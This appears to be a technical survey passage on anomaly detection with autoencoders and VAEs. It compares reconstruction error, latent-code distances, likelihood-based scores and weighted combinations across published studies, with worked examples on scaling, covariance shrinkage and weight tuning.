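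The sum had a higher AUROC than the error alone in 75 of the 100 combinations of digit and code size, a lower one in 23 and the same in two. Of the 23 combinations where it was lower, eight had 1 as the normal digit, five had codes of only 2 or 4 numbers, and ten had codes of 256 numbers or more. With codes of 8 to 128 numbers, the sum had a higher AUROC for every digit except 1.

Denouden and colleagues do not analyse the losses, so the reasons have to be inferred from the figures and the network design. The digit 1 is the easy case because reconstruction error alone already reached 0.998 or 0.999 at every code size, leaving almost no room for improvement.

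In the middle range of code widths, reconstruction error becomes a worse anomaly score as the code widens, while the code becomes more informative. With 2 as the normal digit, the error's AUROC fell from 0.900 with a code of 4 numbers to 0.696 with 64, presumably because the wider code let the network rebuild other digits too. Over the same range, the AUROC of the sum of the error and the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.918 to 0.937. The code contained the information the network needed to rebuild an unfamiliar digit, so the Mahalanobis distance could detect it there.

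With a code of only two numbers, the encoder can't easily keep unfamiliar digits apart from familiar ones. Many of the other digits probably landed among the codes of the 5s, as B lands among ordinary codes, so the distance mostly added noise to an error score that was working well.

The covariance matrix probably explains why the sum's AUROC fell for the widest codes. The encoder appears to reduce each image to 98 numbers, two grids of 7 by 7, before its last layer computes the code. If that layer only forms weighted sums, a code of 128 numbers or more can vary in at most 98 independent directions. Its covariance matrix then has no inverse, and trying to compute one produces distances dominated by rounding errors. The results fit this explanation, since the AUROC fell for all ten digits when the code grew from 64 to 128 numbers and kept falling for most of them as it grew further.

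The overall gain doesn't depend on a lucky choice of code size. The error alone averages an AUROC of 0.917 even with the best code size picked separately for each digit, while the sum averages between 0.951 and 0.959 with a fixed size of 16, 32 or 64 for all digits. Individual results are less certain, because Denouden and colleagues report one figure per combination and no margin of error. For the digit 0, the error's AUROC goes from 0.854 to 0.954 and back to 0.848 as the code widens from 128 to 256 to 512 numbers, which looks like variation between training runs. Their tables also leave out the code distance on its own, so for most digits it is unclear how much the error still contributed to the sum.

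### How a sum can lose the latent signal

On industrial data, the same kind of sum can fail completely. Apartsin and Aperstein built LatAD, a detector for plants that switch between many operating modes. It is a VAE whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each mode found in the training data. The latent term is the negative log-likelihood of a code under the closest Gaussian. Because this term doesn't weight the Gaussians by how common their modes are, rare but legitimate states such as a start-up don't count as faults.

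The terms were tested on the difficult attacks, in which no single channel had an unusual average. The table gives AUROCs from one trained model per plant.

| Score | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.490 | 0.689 |
| Latent term | 0.663 | 0.760 |
| Sum of the two | 0.494 | 0.689 |

Adding the latent term to the reconstruction error barely changed the results, although the latent term alone was the better score on both plants. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the reconstruction error's weak performance to a decoder flexible enough to reconstruct faults accurately. This doesn't explain why adding the latent term had so little effect. The likely reason is that the reconstruction error has larger values and dominates the sum.

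Suppose the latent term averages 10 for normal inputs and 14 for anomalies, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. If the values follow bell curves, its AUROC is 0.92. Suppose also that the reconstruction error averages 200 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 40, so it carries no information about which inputs are anomalies. Adding the two terms lowers the AUROC to 0.53, because the random variation in the error is much larger than the four-point difference between the groups. Dividing each term by its standard deviation first, as Denouden and colleagues did, raises the AUROC to 0.84. This is still below 0.92 because the error adds noise even after rescaling.

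LatAD therefore uses the error only if it passes a test on normal data. The test fits the error term on the first 80% of the normal record and compares its scores there with its scores on the last 20%. If the 95th percentile is more than 1.5 times as high on the later part, LatAD drops the term. The ratio was 5.24 on WADI, 1.17 on HAI and 0.85 on SWaT, so LatAD dropped the term only on WADI. Keeping it raised the average AUROC over five runs from 0.801 to 0.820 on HAI and from 0.947 to 0.960 on SWaT. The test gave the right result on all three plants, but it measures only whether the error is stable on normal data, so it could also keep a stable but useless term.

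On SWaT, reconstruction error was the best single term, scoring 0.965 against 0.952 for a density fitted to the codes. The difficult attacks were large deviations that a decoder cannot reproduce, so they resemble B more than A. But all 38 test windows come from one attack, so SWaT is weak evidence either way.

Apartsin and Aperstein created 1,000 artificial anomalies from the WADI dataset by averaging pairs of normal windows from different modes of operation. The decoder reconstructed these mixtures better than real normal data, so reconstruction error had an AUROC of only 0.08, while latent density reached 0.72. An average of two windows is smoother than either one, so reconstruction error may have failed partly because it tends to be low for simple inputs.

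The latent term's advantage over reconstruction also depends on which version of reconstruction it is compared with. On the difficult HAI attacks, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.757, almost the same as the latent term's 0.760 in the table, though the latent term averaged 0.797 in five further runs. On WADI, an isolation forest, which uses no latent space, scored 0.677, slightly higher than the latent term.

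The larger improvement on WADI came from dividing the plant's 123 channels into groups. A fault in a few channels hardly changes the latent code of the whole plant, for the same reason that a small scratch hardly changes an image's average error. When Apartsin and Aperstein fitted a separate model to each group of closely correlated channels and combined the results, the AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.796 on WADI and from 0.811 to 0.849 on HAI. They developed the grouping on these same plants and say it needs testing on others.

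In a particle physics study, too, the sum of the two terms performed much like the reconstruction error alone. In *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on images of ordinary jets from quarks and gluons and used jets from W bosons, Z bosons and top quarks as anomalies. Their combined score weighted the latent term by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.01, depending on how they prepared the images.

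At a threshold that flags one ordinary jet in a thousand, scores from the latent space alone often detected more anomalies than the reconstruction error did, yet for many networks their AUROC was lower. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a filter that must discard nearly everything uses only the strictest. The best latent score also depended on how Cohen and colleagues prepared the images. The squared length of the code worked well when they took the logarithm of the pixel values or capped them, but a score based on the encoder's standard deviations did better when they only divided the pixels by a constant. Without known anomalies, a user would not know which of the two scores to choose.

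### Judging an input against its neighbours

A detector can also use the latent code to decide how much reconstruction error is normal. In *ARES*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a factory that operates on weekdays and is idle at weekends. Weekday recordings are varied and hard to reconstruct, so even a large error may be normal. At weekends the slightest activity is suspicious, but it adds little to the error, so a single threshold for all days will miss it.

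Their method finds the ten training inputs whose codes lie closest to the new code $z$ and subtracts the median of their errors from the new input's error:

$$r(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - \operatorname*{median}_{n \in N_k(z)} \|n - \hat{n}\|^2$$

Here $N_k(z)$ is the set of those neighbours. An error of 0.1 is high if the neighbours have errors of about 0.02, but ordinary if theirs are about 0.06.

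ARES adds half of a code-distance term, the local outlier factor, to this corrected error. The factor compares the density of training codes around the neighbours of $z$ with the density around $z$ itself. It is near 1 for an ordinary code and larger for one in an unusually sparse region. Because the comparison is local, a code in a loosely packed group does not count as anomalous merely because another group is denser.

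Goodge and colleagues report each part separately. The table gives AUROCs in percent for five of their eleven tests.

| Data | Normal classes | Plain error | Corrected error | Outlier factor | Sum of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One | 96.96 | 97.21 | 91.59 | 97.89 |
| Handwritten digits | Nine | 80.04 | 81.96 | 93.23 | 93.25 |
| Clothing | One | 92.33 | 91.17 | 86.97 | 91.63 |
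| Clothing | Nine | 71.03 | 68.97 | 71.05 | 72.49 |
| Milling machine | Real defects | 71.19 | 68.69 | 87.08 | 89.52 |

The sum beat both of its parts in eight of the eleven tests. The most striking gain, from 80.04 to 93.25 on nine normal digits, came almost entirely from the outlier factor. Correcting the error for its neighbours added only about two points on that test and lowered the result on clothing.

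The outlier factor did better than the corrected error on all four datasets when several classes were normal, but worse on all four when only one was. A network that has learned to rebuild nine digits has probably learned enough kinds of stroke to rebuild the tenth. Its error then does little to distinguish the tenth digit, whose code may still fall in a gap between the others. Denouden and colleagues tested only single digits, so their results may understate how much a latent term can help when the normal data are varied, provided that the distance allows for several groups.

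Goodge and colleagues also replaced the outlier factor with other code distances. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on single digits fell to 87.29, ten points lower than with the corrected error alone. This looks like another problem of scale. They kept the weight at 0.5, which suits a factor whose values stay close to 1. The Mahalanobis distance of a 20-number code varies far more among normal inputs, so at the same weight it probably outweighed the error. Code distances used in a sum should therefore be rescaled before they are compared, or the result depends as much on their units as on the distances themselves.

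### A VAE's penalty and the spread of its codes

The penalty that keeps a VAE's codes near the prior also affects the distances between them. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ holds the codes more tightly to the prior. Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, varied $\beta$ on a standard dataset of network traffic. They trained on normal connections only, with eight-dimensional codes, and scored each new connection by the average distance from its code to the $k$ nearest training codes. The table gives the AUROC for this distance and for reconstruction error, in percent, averaged over four runs.

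| $\beta$ | Distance, $k$ = 1 | Distance, $k$ = 5,000 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.11 | 97.70 | 96.78 |
| 0.00001 | 94.49 | 97.90 | 96.23 |
| 0.01 | 93.47 | 96.82 | 96.44 |
| 0.1 | 91.05 | 95.32 | 96.48 |
| 0.5 | 75.08 | 91.67 | 96.28 |

With a weak penalty and many neighbours, the code distance beat reconstruction error by up to 1.7 points. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it was 4.6 points worse, even with 5,000 neighbours. Reconstruction error hardly changed with $\beta$.

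A strong penalty probably makes the distance less useful in two ways. It pulls the codes of all inputs, including attacks, towards the same region, and it widens the distribution from which the VAE samples each code. Baptiste and colleagues computed distances using these sampled codes, so the added randomness directly affects the score. They suggest using the encoder's mean in future work, which would remove the second problem.

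If this explanation is right, a strong penalty can erase the differences that the score should detect. Scores based on the prior call for a strong penalty because they assume that the codes follow the standard bell curve. Distances to the training codes don't depend on the codes having a particular distribution, so the penalty can be weak.

The gain of 1.7 points is probably optimistic, since Baptiste and colleagues compared many values of $\beta$ and $k$ on the same attacks. With only the nearest neighbour, the distance performed worse than the reconstruction error at every $\beta$. They did not add the two scores, but a sum might improve on both, since one score classified some normal connections correctly when the other did not.

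### When a code distance helps, does nothing or does harm

Measuring a latent code's distance from the training data helps when the model can reconstruct an anomaly but encodes it far from that data. Robot inspection seems to be such a case. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a latent Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar situations with 100% accuracy at every threshold, while reconstruction error was among the worst scores. The distance tended to overfit the normal calibration data, so it may also flag new normal situations that differ from that data. A score based on how well the system predicted its own next code needed no covariance matrix and was still more than 90% accurate at its best threshold.

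The distance does not help detect an unfamiliar input when the encoder gives it a code close to those of normal data. Glazunov and Zarras (2023), in *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation*, point out that VAE training does not control where the encoder places unfamiliar inputs, so their codes may lie far from those of normal data or, like B's, among them.

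The codes of unfamiliar and training inputs sometimes only seem to overlap. Glazunov and Zarras confined all codes to a limited space and found that unfamiliar inputs mostly landed in holes, which are regions where codes are likely under the prior but there are hardly any training codes. A hole can lie close to the centre of the prior, so the distance from a code to its nearest training codes should help identify inputs that land there, while the code's length would not.

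The distance term most often harms the anomaly score when the covariance matrix is poorly estimated. According to *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), the usual estimate is stable only with far more training samples than dimensions. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even when it has one, errors matter most in the directions where the codes vary least, because inverting the matrix greatly magnifies errors in its small eigenvalues (*Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, 2019). If the true variance in some direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, a harmless deviation of 0.1 counts as ten standard deviations instead of one.

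In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) isolated this effect for a chatbot that has to recognise requests outside its domain. They used the 768 features of a text classifier trained on five examples per type of request, and changed only the number of sentences from which they estimated the covariance. The AUROC rose from 85.0 with 60 sentences to 98.9 with about 30,000, and most of the gain came within the first 400. Sixty points can vary in at most 59 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. The pseudoinverse, the usual substitute, ignores the other 709 directions, so a request that is unusual only in those gets no extra distance.

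The standard repair is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists and no direction can get an extremely large weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no extra data, Talur and colleagues raised the AUROC from 85.1 to 94.4. On a version of the data with only three types of request, and so only 15 training sentences, it rose from 71.4 to 94.9. With 1,500 sentences, shrinkage made no difference. Their features come from a classifier instead of an autoencoder, but the mathematics is the same for any code, so shrinkage is an obvious thing to try for the widest codes in Denouden and colleagues' experiment.

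Nearest-neighbour distances do not use a covariance matrix, but they depend on clean training data. Goodge and colleagues added anomalies to a training set of images of nine normal digits. When anomalies made up 0.5% of the set, the AUROC of ARES with ten neighbours fell from 93.3 to 68.4. At 1% it fell to 52.4, barely above chance. The anomalies in the training and test sets were presumably images of the same tenth digit, so a test anomaly could have close neighbours in the training set and look normal. With 500 neighbours, the AUROC fell less, to 81.4 and 68.9, but the result on clean data was lower, at 89.7.

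## Weights, scales and a single likelihood for the combined score

Adding two anomaly scores can hide an anomaly that one of them detects easily. In the line example, the code distance plus the reconstruction error is 8 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C. The reconstruction error alone would flag B, but in the sum B scores lower than C, an ordinary point, and lower than about two thirds of all normal points. The code distance varies ten times as much among normal points as the error does, so it largely determines the order of the sums. If we multiply the error by ten before adding, the sums become 8, 5 and 1. The 99th percentile for normal points is then about 4, and a single threshold flags both anomalies and accepts C.

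### Effective weights

A weighted sum of two terms has the form $S(x) = w_1 s_1(x) + w_2 s_2(x)$. Let $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the mean and standard deviation of term $i$ over normal inputs, and let $t_i = (s_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$ be its standardised value. Substituting gives

$$S = w_1\sigma_1\,t_1 + w_2\sigma_2\,t_2 + (w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2)$$

The bracket is the same for every input, so it does not affect the ranking. The effective weight of a term is therefore $w_i\sigma_i$, its nominal weight times its spread. A term with a large average but little spread, such as one that always stays close to a million, has almost no influence on the ranking.

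Nominal weights can be very misleading when the terms have different scales. Suppose a detector for 784-pixel images gives the pixel error a weight of 0.9 and the code distance a weight of 0.1. If the pixel error is a sum over pixels with a standard deviation of 40, and the code distance has a standard deviation of 2, the effective weights (weight times standard deviation) are 36 and 0.2, so the code distance hardly matters. If the programmer averages over the pixels instead of summing, the standard deviation of the error drops to 0.051 and its effective weight to 0.046. The code distance then has more than four times the effective weight of the error, although the model and the images are the same.

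### Fixed weights, standardised terms and min-max scaling

The simplest way to set the weights is to copy them from an earlier study, as AnoGAN did when it took its $\lambda$ from experiments on faces. A copied weight has the same effect only if the ratio between the spreads of the two terms stays the same. A new dataset, a wider code or a different discriminator layer can change that ratio.

Standardising removes the dependence on units. The user scores some normal inputs held back from training, computes $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for each term, and adds the standardised values $t_i$. Training inputs would be a poor choice because a network often reconstructs them better than new normal inputs, which would make the estimated spread too small. Denouden and colleagues scaled their two terms this way. The constants are fixed before testing. However, standardising equalises only the spreads, so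 a useless term gets the same effective weight as a useful one.

Min-max scaling maps the lowest score in the test set to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$s'(x) = \frac{s(x) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

GANomaly rescales its scores using their range in the test set. For a single term, this preserves the order of the inputs and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. Rescaling becomes a problem when a detector rescales each term separately and then adds them, because the weight of each term becomes one divided by its range in the test set, and that range usually depends on the anomalies.

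Suppose an anomaly P has terms 0.9 and 0.1, and a normal input Q has terms 0.2 and 0.5. If both terms run from 0 to 1 over the test set, P scores 1.0 and Q scores 0.7, so the anomaly correctly ranks higher. If the test set also contains an extreme anomaly whose first term is 10, the scaling divides every first term by ten. P then scores 0.19 and Q scores 0.52, so their order reverses even though their raw terms are unchanged.

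The example also shows that using test information does not necessarily inflate the result, because the term in which anomalies stand out most gets the widest range and therefore the smallest weight. Whether or not the result is inflated, the reported AUROC is for a detector that could not score inputs as they arrive, since the range is known only after the last one has arrived.

### When a second term raises the AUROC

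Even when the terms have equal spreads, a second term adds noise as well as information. A short calculation illustrates how much information it needs to add. The calculation uses simplifying assumptions, whereas real scores are usually skewed and anomalies often vary more than normal data.

Suppose that on normal inputs both terms follow Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is $r$. On OOD inputs the means shift to $m_1$ and $m_2$, while the variances and the correlation stay the same. The sum of the two terms then has variance $2 + 2r$ in both groups, and its mean is $m_1 + m_2$ higher for the OOD inputs.

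The difference between the scores of a random OOD input and a random normal one has mean $m_1 + m_2$ and variance $2(2 + 2r)$. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{sum}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + m_2}{2\sqrt{1+r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. By the same reasoning, the first term alone has an AUROC of $\Phi(m_1/\sqrt{2})$. The sum is better only if

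$$m_2 > m_1\left(\sqrt{2(1+r)} - 1\right)$$

When $m_1 = 2$ and $r = 0$, the first term alone reaches an AUROC of 0.921. Adding a second term with $m_2 = 0.5$ lowers the AUROC to 0.894, even though that term alone is better than chance. Adding one with $m_2 = 1.5$ raises it to 0.960.

The more the terms are correlated, the better the second one has to be. The table keeps $m_1$ at 2.

| Correlation | $m_2$ at which the sum breaks even | AUROC of the second term alone at that point |
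|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.721 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 0.850 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.910 |

Pixel error and discriminator-feature distance are probably strongly correlated, because both are computed from the same reconstruction. This may be why adding feature distance to pixel error has often made little difference. Škvára and colleagues similarly found that averaging the scores of the five or ten best versions of one detector did not improve the average AUROC overall and sometimes lowered it, though GAN-based detectors gained about 0.02.

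For uncorrelated terms, the best weights are proportional to the shifts, so equal weights are best only when the shifts are equal. With shifts of 2 and 0.5, a weighting of four to one gives an AUROC of 0.928, slightly above the 0.921 of the first term alone. Under these assumptions, a second term that is better than chance and uncorrelated with the first always helps if it has the right weight. But the shifts depend on the anomalies, so a user with only normal data cannot calculate the weights.

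The calculation also treats all anomalies as one group, which understates the benefit of combining terms. Suppose half the anomalies resemble B and shift only the first term, while the other half resemble A and shift only the second, in each case by 3. If the terms are uncorrelated, each alone has an AUROC of 0.742, because it is nearly perfect on one half and at chance on the other. Their equal-weight sum has an AUROC of 0.933. Combining terms is therefore most useful when they fail on different anomalies, and an average over the whole test set does not show whether they do.

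### One likelihood instead of two weights

Šmídl and colleagues derived the weights from a model of the data. Their starting point is that a normal input is a point on the model manifold plus some noise, $x = f(z) + e$, where $f$ is the decoder. If the position on the manifold and the noise are independent, the density of $x$ is approximately a product of three factors:

$$p(x) \approx p_z(z)\;\det(J^TJ)^{-1/2}\;p_e(x - \hat{x})$$

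The first factor is the density of the code, which corresponds to a latent term. The last is the density of the residual, which corresponds to reconstruction error. The middle factor corrects for how the decoder stretches latent space. $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian at $z$, a matrix that gives how much each output changes when each number in the code changes.

The correction is easiest to see when the code is a single number. If the decoder stretches an interval of codes to ten times its length, the same share of the data covers ten times the distance, so its density is ten times lower. When the code has several numbers, the decoder scales volumes instead of lengths, and the scaling factor is the product of the singular values of $J$, which equals $\sqrt{\det(J^TJ)}$.

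The paper's wording is loose on two points. It places the noise in the space tangent to the manifold, but the residual has to be orthogonal to the manifold, because a shift along the manifold is just a different code. It also equates the determinant with the product of the squared singular values, but the density formula needs the product of the singular values themselves. *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) had stated both correctly a year earlier. It uses a histogram of the residual lengths of training inputs instead of assuming Gaussian noise, and treats all directions away from the manifold as equally likely.

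With bell-curve noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x) \approx -\log p_z(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(J^TJ) + \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The squared reconstruction error now has weight $1/(2\sigma^2)$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ can be estimated from normal data as the average squared residual per direction orthogonal to the manifold, so setting the weight requires no known anomalies.

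The volume correction also keeps the sum from changing when codes shrink, which GANomaly's training allows. If one-number codes shrink tenfold, they lie closer together and their density rises tenfold. The decoder then stretches them ten times as much, so the correction lowers the density tenfold and the sum stays the same.

In the line example, the codes have variance 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the decoder copies the code onto the line without stretching it. The score is therefore $z^2/2 + e^2/0.02$, up to a constant.

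| Point | Code part | Residual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| B | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

If the normal data follow bell curves, 99% of normal points score below 4.6. A threshold of 4.6 would then flag A and B, with one false alarm per hundred normal points.

### How the likelihood score performs

Šmídl and colleagues compared their likelihood score with reconstruction error on ten small tabular datasets, including breast cancer measurements and handwritten digits recorded as pen positions. For each of five random splits of each dataset, they trained up to 280 autoencoders with different code widths, priors and loss weights, then picked one for each score. When they picked by AUROC on labelled training data, the likelihood score was better on all ten datasets. When they picked without labels, using the lowest reconstruction error for one score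 and the highest likelihood for the other, the likelihood score was better on nine.

The test used only easy anomalies, on the grounds that harder ones lie among dense normal data and may not be anomalies at all. It also included neither a version with the code density alone nor one without the volume correction, so it does not show which part of the formula produced the gain.

Another experiment varied the width of the code on the breast cancer data, which the paper describes as having eight dimensions. The AUROC of reconstruction error barely changed. The likelihood score was best when the code had four to six dimensions and worse with fewer or more, which fits the idea that this score needs a manifold of about the right dimension.

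In a larger comparison, Škvára and colleagues tested the score on 40 tabular datasets alongside other scores for the same family of autoencoders, and concluded that it does not perform well. Its average prediction time was 57 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for ordinary reconstruction error, because each input requires a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. Averaging the reconstruction error over 100 codes drawn from the encoder's distribution took 19 seconds and nearly always gave better results than the ordinary version. They warn that these rankings are very noisy, but the comparison covers four times as many datasets as the original test, and the team included two of the three researchers who had proposed the score, who had no reason to play it down.

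One possible cause of trouble, at least for images, is that the two parts of the likelihood cover very different numbers of dimensions. For the 784-pixel digits with a code of 32 numbers, if the model is exactly right, the residual part adds up noise from 752 directions and has a standard deviation of 19.4 among normal inputs, while the code part has a standard deviation of 4. An anomaly might raise the code part by 10 and leave the residual and the volume correction unchanged. If the scores roughly follow bell curves with the same spread for normal and anomalous inputs, the code part alone then has an AUROC of 0.96 and the full likelihood only 0.64. Standardising the two parts and adding them gives 0.89.

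So the likelihood's weights are correct for estimating density, but they may not be good for detecting a particular kind of anomaly. In high dimensions, ordinary pixel noise can account for most of the differences in density between inputs.

### DAGMM and the joint density of code and error

Another way to avoid setting weights by hand is to treat the reconstruction error as an extra coordinate of the code. Zong, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, introduced a detector of this kind, known as DAGMM. It takes a very short code from an autoencoder and appends measures of how far the copy differs from the input, such as their relative distance and the angle between them. This gives a vector $u$, and the anomaly score is its negative log-density under a mixture of $K$ Gaussians:

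$$A(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\,\mathcal{N}(u;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to component $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are its mean and covariance matrix. With a single component, the score ranks inputs by the Mahalanobis distance of $u$ from the mean. The covariance matrix then standardises the entries of $u$ and discounts information that the code and the error share.

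With several components, the score can reflect that a large error is normal for some codes and suspicious for others. ARES does this by comparing an input with its neighbours. An error that is unusually small for its code also makes an input more anomalous, as it does after Somepalli and colleagues' correction. A weighted sum can do neither, because a larger error always raises the score, and a given error adds the same amount whatever the code.

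DAGMM trains the autoencoder and the mixture together. A second network estimates which component each input belongs to, and the loss adds the average score of the training data to the reconstruction error. The encoder could lower that loss by squeezing the codes together, so the loss also includes a penalty that grows as any variance in the mixture approaches zero. Both added terms are weighted, so weights must still be chosen, but for the training loss rather than the anomaly score.

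In Škvára and colleagues' comparison on tabular data, when they tuned the settings with known anomalies, DAGMM had an average rank of 19.8 among 24 detectors, and only one did worse. The ordinary VAE averaged 6.5. They could not explain DAGMM's result and attributed it to differences in the experimental set-up. They had also written their own implementation of DAGMM, so the rank is some evidence against the method but does not settle whether a joint density is useful.

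More recent top-ranked methods on tabular data use neither DAGMM's mixture nor a weighted sum. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) ranks 45 detectors on 47 datasets. The paper's own method came first. It trains a network to point from each normal input back to the origin and scores the deviation from that direction and length. It was followed by a diffusion-based method, a graph neural network and kernel density estimation, a classical method that places a small bump of probability on every training point and adds up the bumps.

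### The LISA study and its 35% gain

A striking recent claim for a weighted latent term comes from gravitational-wave astronomy. The planned space observatory LISA will record millions of faint double stars at once, and their signals will blend into a background that can hide rarer sources such as merging massive black holes. Cain (2025), in *Manifold Learning for Source Separation in Confusion-Limited Gravitational-Wave Data*, trained an autoencoder on 5,000 simulated one-hour recordings of this background and tested whether it could detect an added source.

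Cain's score is $\alpha\,\epsilon(x) + \beta\,\delta(z)$, where $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error and $\delta$ is the distance from the new code $z$ to a flat eight-dimensional surface. Cain fits this surface by PCA to the 32 training codes nearest to $z$. Reconstruction error alone reached an AUROC of 0.559, and the sum reached 0.752 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$.

Cain chose these weights from 35 combinations by computing the AUROC of each on the labelled test recordings, 200 with only background and 400 with an added source. The reported figure is therefore the best result on the same data used to choose the weights. However, only the ratio of the weights affects how the inputs are ranked, and the 35 combinations contain just 16 different ratios, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 0.19.

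The best pair had the smallest $\alpha$ and the largest $\beta$ tested. The AUROC might have risen further with less weight on the reconstruction error, perhaps with none, but the study did not test the code distance alone. Cain reads the four-to-one ratio as a sign of useful structure in latent space, but warns that the values depend on the scale of the two terms. Since the terms were not standardised, the ratio does not measure their relative importance.

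A follow-up, *Global Structure in Learned Latent Representations of Confusion-Limited LISA Data* (2026), kept the weights at 0.5 and 2 and trained three new autoencoders. The weighted sum averaged 0.766, so the gain persists without retuning on the same kind of simulated data. But a mixture of 48 Gaussians fitted to the latent codes, without reconstruction error, averaged 0.856.

The local distance may do worse because it ignores how far along the surface a code lies in latent space, just as reconstruction error does for inputs in input space. A code can be far from all training codes and still lie on the flat surface through its nearest neighbours, as A lies on the line. Its local distance is then zero, while a fitted density would be very low there.

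However, the density's advantage depends on the number of Gaussians. Mixtures with one to eight components scored between 0.716 and 0.756, slightly below the weighted sum, and 48 components gave the highest AUROC of the ten values tested. The study did not add the reconstruction error to the mixture score, so it is unknown whether the error still contributes anything.

### Three standardised terms for railway doors

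*Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (September 2026) handles scaling better but has a similar problem with the weights. Bouketta, Niar and colleagues recorded 4,960 cycles of doors opening and closing on a passenger train in service. Each cycle has five signals: door position, motor current, voltage, and separate indicators for closed and locked.

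The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error, the squared distance of the code from the average training code, and a measure of whether the signals move together as usual. This last term compares the correlations between signals with their averages over normal cycles, separately for the opening and closing phases. A door that reports being locked while it is still moving may have five plausible signals but the wrong relationship between them.

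Bouketta and colleagues standardise each term on 620 normal validation cycles and then apply weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, in that order. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation scores. The test set had 969 normal cycles and 192 anomalous ones, of which 12 were real faults and 180 were artificial faults inserted into normal recordings.

| Score | Share of anomalies found | F1 |
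|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Without the latent term | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Without the consistency term | 0.891 | 0.920 |
| Reconstruction error only | 0.781 | 0.847 |
| Latent term only | not reported | 0.474 |
| Consistency term only | not reported | 0.456 |

The latent term detects anomalies poorly on its own but improves the combined score when given a small weight, as the calculation for normal distributions predicts. Adding it catches four more of the 192 anomalies and produces between six and nine fewer false alarms, depending on whether the count is calculated from the printed precision or false-alarm rate.

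The team chose the weights by F1, trying all combinations in steps of 0.1. Computing F1 requires anomalies, and they report that only the test set contained any, so the weights must have been tuned on the test set. The effect on the score is probably small, because two neighbouring combinations scored 0.952 and 0.950. But it does affect the comparison in the table, because when the team removed a term, they rescaled the remaining weights without searching for new ones. The table therefore compares a score from tuned weights with scores from untuned weights.

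The full detector flagged only five of the 969 normal test cycles, whereas a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 48 if the test cycles resemble the validation cycles. Unusually regular door movements on the test days could explain the difference, but the study gives no reason for it, and the false-alarm rate may be higher on other days. The detector found all 12 real faults, and none of the rival methods did.

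### Tuning with and without known anomalies

Both studies used known anomalies to choose weights, and Škvára and colleagues show how much such choices can affect a comparison. They sampled up to 100 settings for each detector and dataset, then selected the best one in two ways. The first used validation data that included half of the available anomalies. The second used only normal validation data and, for deep models, selected the setting that gave those data the lowest anomaly scores.

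On tabular data, the one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, came first when anomalies guided the selection. Nearest-neighbour distance came first when they did not. Much of the support vector machine's lead came from a wide search over its settings. With its usual kernel and one parameter fixed at a common default, its average rank fell from 2.9 to 8.1 and its AUROC dropped by 0.06, which put it behind VAEs. When a new method beats an untuned rival, the difference in tuning may therefore explain its lead.

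Many detectors performed worse when their settings were selected using validation data with only a few known anomalies than when they were selected using normal data alone. Performance fell most for the support vector machine and somewhat for the VAE, but little for nearest-neighbour distance, the Wasserstein autoencoder and one flow model. The selected settings may fit the few known cases by chance. The weights of a combined score could fit by chance in the same way if someone sets them using five known faults.

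Choosing the weights that give the lowest scores on normal data does not work either. Halving every weight halves every score without changing the order. If the weights must add up to 1, this rule puts all the weight on the term with the smallest average, which depends on its units. A likelihood avoids this because its density must integrate to 1, so shrinking a term is not enough to improve it. For an ordinary sum of standardised terms, equal weights chosen in advance are a reasonable default when there are no known anomalies. If there are enough known anomalies to tune the weights, some should be held out to test the result.

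## Whether a generative model's likelihood can flag unfamiliar inputs

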